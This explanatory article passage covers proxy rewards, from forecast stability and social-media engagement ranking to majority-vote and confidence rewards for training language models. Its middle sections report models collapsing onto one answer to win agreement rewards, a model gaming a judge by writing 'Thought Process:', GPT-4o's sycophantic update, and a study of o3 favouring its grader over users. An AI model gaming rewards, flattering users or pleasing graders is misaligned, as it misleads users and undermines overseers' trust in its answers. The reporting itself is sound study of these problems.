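They used this score to train a seasonal autoregressive model on the 414 hourly series in M4, with λ = 0.5 and forecasts up to 24 hours ahead. They compared it with the same model fitted in the usual way, to predict one hour ahead. For the median series, forecasts of the same hour varied 15.8% less between updates. Squared error was 3.9% higher one hour ahead, but it was lower from the third hour onwards, by about 6% at 9–12 hours.

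The improvement at longer lead times may have little to do with stability, because training with the new score also used all 24 hours, while the standard fit used only the next one. Training on the same score with λ = 0 would separate the two effects, but Ma and colleagues do not report that comparison.

Adding a revision penalty also makes the score improper. A forecaster whose beliefs have changed can improve the expected score by reporting something between the old forecast and the new belief. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the score penalises justified revisions as much as needless ones. If a cold spell raises demand for winter clothing, for example, the score still penalises a forecaster who correctly raises the forecast.

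Van Belle, Wen and colleagues train a network to forecast a whole distribution without assuming its shape, and combine the CRPS with a penalty on the Wasserstein distance between successive forecasts. Accepting a 1% worse CRPS reduced revisions by about 30% on monthly M4 data and 65% on M5, while accepting a 10% worse CRPS reduced them by 69% and 92%.

Very heavy penalties flattened the forecasts. With λ = 0.875, the CRPS on M4 was 47% worse than without a penalty, and the forecasts still changed slightly between updates. Keeping the first forecast for each date removed all revisions and made the CRPS only 29% worse. On M5, the same policy made it 4.3% worse.

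Developers can also direct the penalty at the tails of the distribution, which matter to a manager deciding how much safety stock to hold. On M4, for the same 1% loss in overall CRPS, a tail-focused penalty reduced revisions in the tails by 51%, compared with 40% for the ordinary penalty. But a version of the CRPS that emphasises the tails worsened by 3.9% instead of 2.4%. The manager would get steadier but less accurate estimates of unusually high demand.

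### Whether stability has to cost accuracy

Van Belle, Wen and colleagues see an inherent trade-off between accuracy and stability in most settings, because a forecaster who avoids revisions also gives up the benefit of new information. Other researchers doubt that the trade-off is so general. Pritularga and Kourentzes found only a weak correlation between the two in simulated and real demand data, and Zsoter and colleagues found the same in weather forecasts. Godahewa and colleagues call the trade-off "perceived" and report cases where both improved.

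The blending example is consistent with both views. Any smoothing makes an ideal new forecast less accurate, but some smoothing improves a noisy one, and adding more reduces accuracy only once the weight passes its best value.

A weak correlation between stability and accuracy across forecasting methods does not show how stabilising one method would affect its accuracy. A method may make large revisions because it learns a lot from new data, or because it is noisy. Methods of the first kind tend to be accurate and those of the second inaccurate, so a comparison that includes both may show little correlation, even though smoothing would harm the first kind and help the second.

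Some planners may also be right to give up a little accuracy for stability. Pritularga and Kourentzes found that even forecasts more stable than those from the true demand process could improve inventory decisions, as long as accuracy did not fall much. Here the planner's target is the total cost of running the inventory, and forecast error is only a proxy for it.

### Testing for too much smoothing

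Economists have a test for excessive smoothing that does not require knowing the ideal forecast. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, calls a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available at the time. If a forecaster can tell that the next revision will probably be upwards, the forecast should be higher now. Revisions to an efficient forecast are therefore uncorrelated with earlier revisions.

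Suppose a planner receives ideal forecasts but publishes w times the last published forecast plus (1 − w) times the new one. Each published revision then equals w times the previous published revision plus (1 − w) times the ideal revision. Over a long run of similar updates, the correlation between successive published revisions is w. With w = 0.4, a published rise of 10 units is followed on average by another rise of 4 at the next update, even without further news.

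Noise has the opposite effect, because the noise in one forecast disappears in the next. If every update in the earlier example brings an ideal revision of variance 3 and fresh noise of variance 2, the correlation between unblended revisions is −0.29. Blending at every update with w = 0.31 brings the correlation to zero and also gives the lowest error. This weight is lower than 0.4 because the last published forecast now contains some noise too. At w = 0.8 the correlation is +0.61. A negative correlation therefore suggests that more smoothing could help, and a positive one suggests that the forecaster has smoothed too much or is slow to take in news.

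Nordhaus applied the test to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a positive correlation in 50 of 51 cases. Each date provides only a few revisions, so *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) pools them across dates to make the test more powerful.

Both forecasters in the shop simulation would fail this test. Each one's second revision is always half the size of the first, in the same direction for the stable forecaster and in the opposite direction for the unstable one. Anyone who noticed either pattern could correct the forecasts before ordering. But the test cannot detect problems in a forecast that never changes, because it has no revisions to correlate, so developers also need to check accuracy against outcomes.

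## Agreement and approval as rewards for language models

Some developers reward a language model when its answers agree with each other, because agreement is much easier to measure than correctness. Others reward it when users or a second model approve of its answers. Agreement and approval usually go with good answers, but a model can also raise either one without answering any better. A model that always gives the same answer agrees perfectly with itself even if the answer is wrong, just as a forecast that never changes is perfectly stable.

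Developers usually use *reinforcement learning* to teach models to reason. The model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For a maths problem, the program compares the final answer with an answer key. Good answer keys are expensive, and the hardest problems may not have one. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) examines methods that replace the key with a reward calculated from the model's own outputs.

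### How a vote becomes a reward

The best-known of these methods, TTRL, uses a *majority-vote reward*. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model attempts the same question several times, with enough randomness for the attempts to differ.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the label.
3. Every attempt with that answer gets a reward of 1, and every other attempt gets 0.
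4. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, which gives the attempt's *advantage*.
5. Training adjusts the model to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 15. Out of ten attempts, five give 12, three give 15, and two give other wrong answers.

| Answer | Attempts | Advantage with the vote | Advantage with an answer key |
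|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong) | 5 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| 15 (correct) | 3 | −0.5 | +0.7 |
| Others (wrong) | 2 | −0.5 | −0.3 |

The vote therefore makes the correct answer less likely. He and colleagues calculate how far this could go in one round if training found the best possible model for a fixed label. Let p be the probability of the majority answer. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the previous model, and β is the strength of that penalty. The new probability is

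p′ = kp / (kp + 1 − p), where k = e^(1/β).

With k = 2, the odds of the majority answer double in every round.

| Round | Probability of 12, which is also the expected reward | Probability of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 67% | 20% |
| 2 | 80% | 12% |
| 3 | 89% | 7% |

A real update moves the model only part of the way, but in the same direction. If 12 had been correct, the same updates would have raised accuracy from 50% to 89%. The updates strengthen whichever answer the model already preferred, an effect that He and colleagues call *sharpening*.

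The average reward on a question is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, so it reaches its maximum of 1 when every attempt gives the same answer. Every advantage is then zero, so the reward for that question no longer changes the model, even if the unanimous answer is wrong.

### Rewarding confidence instead

Other methods reward the model's confidence instead of using a vote. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Entropy* measures how evenly it spreads these probabilities, and is zero when the model is certain. Some developers reward low entropy. Others reward the probability of the complete response, or *self-certainty*, which is the average distance between the model's probabilities and an even spread over its whole vocabulary. These rewards all use the model's internal probabilities.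 They differ from rewards based on the confidence a model states in its answer, which can penalise overconfidence.

Each version fails differently. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls as the response gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token response has one of 0.00003. When He and colleagues rewarded this probability, the model's responses became very short. Rewarding low average entropy produced repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Self-certainty and majority voting worked for longer in their comparison, but Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that self-certainty eventually led to collapse in every setting they tried.

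### Early gains and later collapse

Majority voting can produce large gains in accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that a majority-voting method called TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The model trained on the competition questions without seeing the answers.

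He and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 maths problems, using votes to reward one copy and an answer key to reward the other. Early in training, the copy rewarded by votes matched or beat the other on three competition benchmarks. Its accuracy then fell while its reward kept rising, much as true quality falls when developers optimise too hard against a reward model. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of the majority-vote runs by He's team, *reward accuracy*, the share of rewards that match those an answer key would have given, fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. He's team also varied four training settings across five rewards, and nearly every combination eventually got worse. The most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps.

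Reward accuracy can fall simply because the model gives the same answer more often. At the start of TTRL training, 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose ten attempts at a hard problem produce nine different wrong answers, one of them twice. Majority voting wrongly rewards the two matching attempts but correctly gives the other eight no reward, so 80% of the rewards are right. If training later makes all ten attempts give the same wrong answer, none of the rewards are right. Once all attempts at each question give the same answer, reward accuracy equals the share of questions the model answers correctly.

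Some runs end in almost complete failure. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that as accuracy collapsed during training, the number of different final answers their models gave fell sharply, until the models gave the same answer to every question in a batch and then across batches. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of these majority-vote runs, the accuracy of the model's attempts fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward rose.

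Rahman and colleagues found a similar failure in Qwen2.5-3B, which they trained on science questions with majority voting. Its accuracy improved at first but collapsed after 500 steps. By step 846, the model gave 0 as its final answer to every question and received full reward because all its attempts agreed. It answered 0 even after correctly calculating that a solution needed 68.4 g of sucrose in 100 g of water, and after deriving the correct formula for a wheel's maximum speed. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had already pointed out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could exploit majority voting by answering 0 to every maths problem.

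A model can lose the ability to solve some questions even while its average accuracy holds steady or rises. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time and another 30% of the time, with a single wrong answer to each making up the rest. If training by majority vote makes the model always give its most common answer, its average accuracy rises from 45% to 50%, but it can no longer solve the second question. Ye and colleagues' results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which they trained by voting on the test questions themselves, show this effect. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, average accuracy hardly changed, going from 6.9% to 6.7%, but the number of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from seven to two. On the MATH-500 benchmark, average accuracy rose from 44.4% to 52.5%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in four attempts fell from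 65.0% to 57.8%.

### Why wrong votes can still teach a model

Voting sometimes teaches a model to solve questions it usually gets wrong, which it could not do if it only strengthened existing preferences one question at a time. He et al. trained a separate copy of a model on each of six questions, using an entropy reward that mostly favoured wrong answers. The copies still learned to answer two unseen questions that the original model had got wrong.

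Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain such results by looking at whole batches. Each training step combines the updates from many questions into one change to the model's parameters. With 64 or more questions in a batch, a question's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore has little effect unless the errors on many questions push the parameters in the same direction.

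Errors in unrelated directions largely cancel out. If 100 questions each contribute an error of the same size, the combined error is about 10 times as large as a single error if their directions are random, but 100 times as large if they all point the same way. Correct rewards share a direction, so in a large enough batch their combined effect is much larger than that of random errors.

The simplest case is a reward that a program flips at random. If r is the true reward, 0 or 1, and the program flips it with probability ε, the expected result is

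(1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r) = ε + (1 − 2ε)r.

Subtracting the group average removes the constant ε, so flipping 20% of the rewards shrinks the expected update to 60% of its original size without changing its direction.

To test the idea, Wilson and colleagues calculated the updates that different rewards would produce from the same set of responses by Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They measured the cosine of the angle between each update and the one from true labels, after correcting for the random choice of questions. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions, and −1 means opposite ones.

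| Reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Cosine with the true update |
|---|---|---|
| True labels with random flips | 20% | 1.01 |
| True labels with flips that depend on response length | 20% | 0.29 |
| True labels with flips that depend on response length | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty | 23% | 0.98 |
| Self-certainty alone | Not defined | 0.90 |
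| Response length alone | Not defined | −0.42 |

The first value exceeds 1 only because of sampling error. Flipping rewards by length, so that the longest correct responses lost their reward and the shortest incorrect ones gained it, did far more damage than flipping the same number at random. Majority voting was indistinguishable from true labels on all five models tested. Confidence rewards did slightly worse, because they favour confident responses on every question. A self-certainty reward adjusted for length had a cosine of only 0.76 to 0.79 on two Llama models.

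Other experiments support the same distinction. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. In another, a checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. But frequent random errors can still make some models collapse, as Llama-3.1-8B did when 30% of the rewards were flipped.

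### The conditions for success

Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base, once with votes and once with true labels, on the same 256 questions at each step. After 20 steps, voting had raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 by 23.7 percentage points and true labels had raised it by 26.2. The gap was larger for the most common answer among 64 attempts, whose accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting but to 84.5% with true labels. Voting had therefore mostly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have reached by a vote. However, of 66 difficult test problems with a wrong majority answer before training, 13 had a correct one after training with votes, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

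These results are compatible with the collapses because these runs were much shorter. Even over nine steps, the voting errors accumulated slightly faster than random errors would, though much more slowly than the useful signal. The share of responses from which a program could extract an answer also fell from 84% at step 8 to 75% at step 20.

Voting is safest when a model's mistakes differ from question to question. A model that answers 0 to everything fails this condition completely, because each wrong vote for 0 makes 0 more likely on other questions. A plausible explanation for collapse is that mistakes are scattered at first, then one answer starts winning votes on unrelated questions, and its errors accumulate.

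The batch must also be large enough for scattered errors to cancel out. Wilson and colleagues estimate a crossover at roughly 40 to 50 questions for Qwen3-4B-Base. Doubling their batch to 512 did not close the gap with true labels. The votes also need to come from the current model. Labels from a frozen copy of the original model were nearly as accurate but produced far less of the useful update.

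It is less clear whether to reuse questions. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied ones, because errors can build up when a model returns to the same questions. In experiments by He and colleagues, small training sets were safer. Over 600 steps, models trained on 32 or 128 problems did not collapse, while those trained on 512 or more did. The researchers think this is because a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally. Another likely reason is that a model trained on 32 problems soon gives the same answer to each one every time, after which the problems produce no further updates. In one test, accuracy on two other benchmarks improved even though nearly all 32 majority answers were wrong.

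The effect of majority voting also depends on the starting model. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, only the maths-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B made lasting gains with majority voting before any extra training. Llama-3.2-3B also made lasting gains after the team trained it on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked examples with explicit reasoning. Training it on the same text and then on solutions without the reasoning did not help with voting.

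### Stabilisers and small amounts of true labels

Ye and colleagues still use a vote to decide the reward, but they mask the answer tokens during training, so the model learns only from the reasoning before them. Their method also rewards each answer according to its share of the vote and adds extra votes that take little compute, in which the model compares pairs of its own attempts. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average score over nine benchmarks was 43.3, compared with 43.9 for true labels and 41.4 for the best version trained with ordinary voting. The model stayed stable for ten passes through the data, but collapsed without the masking.

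Masking fits Wilson and colleagues' account well, because it removes the easiest way for errors to add up across questions. When Ye and colleagues restored 25% of the normal update to the answer tokens, training remained stable, but restoring 75% made it collapse quickly. But masking cannot correct a wrong majority answer. When the Llama model trained on test questions with the full method, the share of MATH-500 problems it solved at least once in four attempts still fell, from 65.0% to 61.2%.

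Counting more votes does not solve this problem either. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with masking but without the extra comparisons, increasing attempts per question from 8 to 64 took five times as long and changed the average score by only 0.04 points. More attempts reduce random variation in the vote, but they do not change which answer the model is most likely to give.

Zhang and colleagues instead reward reasoning that leads consistently to its own conclusion. After each step, they measure whether the model assigns its eventual answer a higher probability than the other answers it has sampled. This should penalise a response in which the model calculates 68.4 g but then answers 0. A Llama model trained this way scored 51.2% on MATH-500, compared with 51.8% when trained on true labels. The comparison between answers is impossible once every attempt gives the same one, so the method adds a bonus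 for exploring less likely steps.

In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) give less weight to questions on which the model's answers have become too uniform, and use the model's confidence to improve the vote. On Qwen2.5-7B, these changes raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 51.6% with ordinary voting to 53.8%. Training with true labels raised it to 78.7%, though this overstates what labels would achieve on new questions, because the model trained on the test questions with their answers. Even so, the comparison shows that the changes left many wrong majorities in place.

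Gupta and Joshi conclude that stabilisers with no outside information can delay collapse but cannot correct a consensus that is systematically wrong. In one study they review, true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose them at random. Wilson and colleagues' formula may explain the difference. When errors share a direction, the damage in a large batch is proportional to the share of wrong labels, so correcting a random fifth of the wrong labels removes only about a fifth of the damage. Targeted labels can stop the errors from sharing a direction.

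Automatic checks can also supply outside information. One method in the review accepts a majority answer only if a program can prove it in the formal language Lean. For three models, its average score across nine benchmarks matched that of true labels (35.40 and 35.56 in one comparison). The check does not have to be very accurate if developers use it cautiously. Another method gave extra weight to votes that a software tool confirmed and beat ordinary voting in all 15 comparisons, even though only 25–39% of the answers the tool accepted were correct. Discarding the answers that failed the check made results worse.

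### Approval from users and graders

Many requests to a chatbot have no answer that a program can extract and count, so developers also use approval as a reward. Rewarding approval is likely to produce errors in the same direction. If users tend to prefer replies that agree with them, those replies will get higher rewards on every topic, and larger batches will not cancel the effect.

On April 28, 2025, OpenAI began to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the model most ChatGPT users had, because the update had made it too sycophantic. OpenAI had released the update three days earlier, according to its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

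The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. A new reward can tip a model towards flattery even with less than half of the total weight. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering reply 2 points higher. If the ratings have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the honest reply scores higher overall only if 1 − w is greater than 2w, which means the ratings must have less than a third of the weight.

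The checks before release used similar proxies. The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that specifically measured flattery, and it released the update. It later said that such concerns should be able to block a release even when the metrics are good. OpenAI's account is evidence that approval contributed to the problem, but it does not show how much, because it does not separate the effect of the ratings from those of the other changes.

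A model can also learn to win the approval of an automatic grader. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that tended to accept responses with a phrase that typically introduces reasoning. After another model was trained against this judge, 94% of that model's responses consisted of the phrase "Thought Process:".

It is hard to tell whether a model gives good answers to help its users or to please its grader, because both aims usually call for the same behaviour. To separate them, Højmark and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed whose wishes it followed. Later versions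 followed the grader's wishes more often, which suggests that the training had strengthened this tendency. The result comes from a single run and relies on beliefs the researchers instilled, so it does not show how often a finished model would favour a grader in ordinary use.

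## Why predicted engagement misses what users value

A social media feed has room for a few dozen of the thousands of posts that a platform could show. Ideally the platform would choose the posts with the highest *utility*, the value a user gets from an item, but it rarely observes utility. It does record *engagement*, which includes clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. Most major platforms therefore predict how each user will engage with each post and rank posts by those predictions, as the Knight First Amendment Institute explains in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*

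### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

On August 13, 2026, X (formerly Twitter) published the working weights of its "For You" feed, as Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code, describes the main steps:

1. The system gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers.
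2. A model makes about 60 predictions for each post, such as the probability that this user will like, reply to or report it.
3. The system multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results.
4. It adjusts the totals. For example, it multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75 and lowers the scores of further posts by the same author.
5. It selects 50 posts, removes any that fail a final visibility check, and shows 35.

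According to Social Media Today, the weights were about 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. They were −234 for a report, −59 for a mute, −43 for a tap on "not interested" and −31 for a block. Suppose the model makes the following predictions for two posts.

| Action | Weight | Probability, post A | Probability, post B | Points, post A | Points, post B |
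|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 4% | 0.050 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 6% | 0.050 | 0.300 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| "Not interested" | −43 | 0.1% | 0.3% | −0.043 | −0.129 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | 0.01% | −0.002 | −0.023 |
| Total | | | | 0.095 | 0.208 |

Post B ranks first, although the user is less likely to like it, three times as likely to tap "not interested" and ten times as likely to report it. The high probability of a reply outweighs all of this, even if the reply would be angry.

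The weights apply to the probability that this particular user will take each action, not to counts of actions. One report therefore does not cancel 468 likes, as some people concluded by dividing 234 by 0.5. Reports are so rare that they would not affect the ranking without a large weight. A weight reflects both how common an action is and how much the platform values it, so it does not directly measure utility.

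Platforms also change their weights often. In Twitter's first published formula, from 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, according to NYU CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*. In August 2026, it counted as much as five retweets. By early December, the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight of "not interested" had moved to −55.72, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the code by a user named Mick.

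X recently changed how it weights replies in response to angry replies. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) quotes X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, who said the reply prediction had been the largest contributor to users seeing ragebait. X had therefore given replies to friends' posts what Bier called a "15x boost". In the published code, the change applies to original posts when the user and the author follow each other. It adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, making the weight four times as large. If the user and post A's author followed each other and post B came from a stranger, A's score would rise to 0.245 and B's would fall to 0.156.

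### Accurate predictions of the wrong quantity

A feed can fail because its model predicts engagement badly, or because it predicts engagement well but engagement differs from what users value. In the second case, more accurate predictions can make users worse off.

Suppose a user clicks on a gossip item 30% of the time when the platform offers it, and on a long article 20% of the time. Reading the gossip is worth 0.2 units of utility to the user, and reading the article is worth 1. Offering the gossip therefore gives an average utility of 0.06, and offering the article gives 0.20. The platform has room for one of them and offers whichever it predicts will get more clicks.

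| Predictions | Click rate | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the two items wrongly 30% of the time | 27% | 0.102 |
| Always rank them correctly | 30% | 0.060 |

The better predictor raises clicks by 11% and lowers utility by 41%, because the old one sometimes showed the user the article by mistake. An engineer who tested both against recorded clicks would see only an improvement. More data can correct bad predictions of clicks, but clicks still wouldn't measure utility, just as medical spending didn't measure illness however well it was predicted.

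Economists call the preferences they infer from people's choices *revealed preferences*, and the ones people report *stated preferences*. A platform that treats engagement as utility assumes that choices reveal what users value. This assumption can fail when users choose impulsively, and even when every choice is a good one.

### Impulsive and reflective choices

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may want more chips, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. In their model the platform wants to make its users happy, so the result does not depend on the pursuit of profit.

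The model divides each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, the impulsive self goes on to the next with probability p, whatever the reflective self wants. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app.

Each item is worth v on average while the user is still interested, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. Interest survives each item with probability q, so the user wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, further items are worth nothing but still cost W each, and impulse extends the session by an average of p/(1 − p) items. Therefore

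session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p), and
utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

With v = 2 and W = 1, different kinds of content give these results.

| Content | p | q | Items per visit | Utility per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| More tempting | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more tempting | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| As tempting as the user will accept | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
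| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

The last two rows have the same session length, but the user gains nothing from one and 10 units from the other. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell them apart. If it keeps making its content more tempting, sessions get longer until a visit isn't worth the user's time. The user then quits "cold turkey", and engagement drops from its highest level to zero.

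Tempting content can also be more enjoyable. If v rises with temptation as 2 + 0.8p, utility climbs from 5 to a peak of 6 at p = 0.5, where sessions last 6 items. Sessions are longest at p = 0.90, lasting 13.6 items, but utility there is zero. Utility therefore rises with session length up to 6 items and then falls, but an observer can't locate that peak from session lengths alone.

Kleinberg and colleagues count only the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones, a judgment about welfare that behaviour alone cannot confirm. They also assume users can estimate what a visit is worth. People who open an app out of habit and regret it afterwards would not quit at the point the model predicts, so a platform could make its content even more tempting without losing them.

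The model is a reason to be careful with signals that users produce without deciding to. The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the apparent absence of viewing time from Twitter's 2023 formula, because people cannot help staring at some posts they would never share. The August 2026 code includes viewing time, with a weight of 0.004 per predicted second, so 125 predicted seconds add as many points as a like predicted with certainty.

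### How niche items disappear

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) shows that engagement can mislead even when users always choose the best option available. In its model, a platform recommends two items at each visit, and the user picks one or neither. A popular item has an average utility of 1 for everyone. A niche item has an average utility of −1 for most users, but (1 − f)/f for the small fraction f who are fans, so its average over all users is zero, the same as for choosing neither.

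Each option's appeal varies randomly around its average. Under a standard model of this variation, if the two items have average utilities a and b, then

probability of picking an item = (eᵃ + eᵇ)/(1 + eᵃ + eᵇ), and
expected utility = ln(1 + eᵃ + eᵇ).

Two popular items therefore give an engagement of 2e/(1 + 2e) = 0.845 and a utility of ln(1 + 2e) = 1.86. With one popular and one niche item, non-fans have an engagement of 0.755 and a utility of 1.41. As f approaches zero, fans stop affecting average engagement, but each fan's utility grows, so their combined contribution to average utility, f × (1 − f)/f = 1 − f, approaches 1. The mixed pair therefore gives 10.6% less engagement (0.755) and 29% more utility (2.41) than two popular items.

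The two measures differ because engagement has a ceiling. Fans already pick something 84.5% of the time when they see two popular items, so finding their favourite niche can raise that rate by at most 15.5 percentage points, however much they love it. If fans are rare enough, a platform maximises engagement by never showing the niche item, even if it values future visits.

Besbes and colleagues propose a policy that starts with a mixed pair and learns from the user's choices. A fan almost always picks the niche item, while someone who is not a fan picks it only 9% of the time. A visit without a niche pick is strong evidence that the user is not a fan, so the platform switches to two popular items. Users who are not fans see the mixed pair for only 1.1 visits on average. The *discount factor* in the table is the weight the platform gives to each visit relative to the one before.

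| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

For a far-sighted platform, the loss in engagement nearly disappears, while utility rises by about 54%. The policy does this without measuring utility, because users' choices reveal which of them are fans.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the assumption that fans get enormous utility from the niche item. On a mixed visit, everyone else's utility falls by 24%, from 1.86 to 1.41. If 1% of users are fans, the niche item is worth 99 to each of them in the model, and a mixed visit gives an average utility of 2.38. If the item were worth only 9 to each fan, the average would be 1.48, which is less than two popular items give. A far-sighted platform would still benefit from finding these fans, but average utility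 would rise by at most about 4%. The calculation also assumes that one person's gain can make up for another's loss.

The platform in this example also knows in advance how much people like each type of item. Besbes and colleagues dropped that assumption in simulations and used a simpler policy. It shows mixed pairs for a fixed number of visits, then only the type the user picked more often. The conflict between engagement and utility remained when the niche item appealed to few enough users, and a far-sighted platform again gave up very little engagement. The model leaves out users who tire of a type of content or whose tastes change.

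### Inferring value from one trusted signal

Instead of choosing weights by hand, a platform could estimate from a user's behaviour whether they valued an item. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) do this in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* with an *anchor*, a single signal whose meaning they assume. They tested the method on Twitter notifications that recommended tweets. Their anchor was the "See less often" button, and they assumed that nobody presses it for a tweet they value.

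A simplified example shows how the anchor helps interpret other behaviour. Suppose users value half of their notifications and press the button on 1% of all notifications. They press it only on notifications they do not value, so they press it on 2% of those. If they press it on only 0.14% of the notifications they reply to, then they do not value 0.14/2, or 7%, of the notifications they reply to, and they value the other 93%.

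Clicks are harder to interpret, because people often open a notification to find out whether they want it. Suppose users press the button on 1.4% of the notifications they click on. By the same calculation, 70% of the clicked notifications are unwanted, which suggests that a click is a sign of an unwanted notification. But if users press the button on 4% of the unwanted notifications they click on, rather than 2%, only 35% of the clicked notifications are unwanted. Milli and colleagues encountered this problem in three days of data from the platform. They started from a 50% chance that a user valued a notification, and the table shows how each behaviour changed that estimate.

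| Behaviour | Ignoring the effect of opening on "See less often" | Including it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 32% | 65% |
| Watched a video | 25% | 77% |
| Followed a link | 32% | 84% |
| Replied | 57% | 93% |
| Stayed more than 12 seconds | 25% | 95% |

The method can also learn from combinations of behaviours, whereas a weighted sum counts each behaviour separately. Spending a long time in the app indicated a 91% chance that the user valued the notification if they had opened it from the phone's home screen, but only a 64% chance if they had clicked on it when already in the app.

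These percentages depend on strong assumptions. To estimate how opening a notification affects use of the "See less often" button, the team assumed that users valued none of the notifications Twitter sent at random and half of those its algorithm chose. They then checked whether the order of the behaviours looked reasonable, but did not compare the estimates with users' own accounts of what they valued. The method may also count an angry user as satisfied if they reply furiously but never press the button, which could help explain why replies scored 93% here but later brought ragebait into X's feed.

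The choice of anchor needs evidence too. A "favourite" is not always a positive signal, because users also favourited tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation. Besbes and colleagues add that the method estimates whether a user values an item, not how much. It would therefore give little weight to finding an item that a few people love.

### Learning from return visits

Whether users come back may be a better indicator of utility than how they behave during a session. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, users start a visit only by reflective choice, although impulse can then prolong it.

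Suppose the value of the user's time elsewhere, W, varies from day today. The user opens the app whenever the utility of a session is above zero, which happens when W is less than the session's total value divided by its length. In the earlier table, two kinds of content have 10-item sessions. The most tempting content has a total value of 10, or 1 per item, while the content that stays interesting for longer has a total value of 20, or 2 per item. If W is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 4, the user visits on 25% of days for the most tempting content and 50% for the content that stays interesting for longer. Return visits therefore distinguish the two kinds of content even though their sessions are the same length.

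They still don't measure utility exactly. The starting content is also worth 2 per item, so it too brings the user back on 50% of days, but its five-item sessions give only half as much value per visit. Outside the model, people also return because of habit, a notification or a friend's message. A return may follow hundreds of posts, so it is hard to tell which of them brought the user back, and the platform has to wait to see whether the user returns.

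### What users say they want

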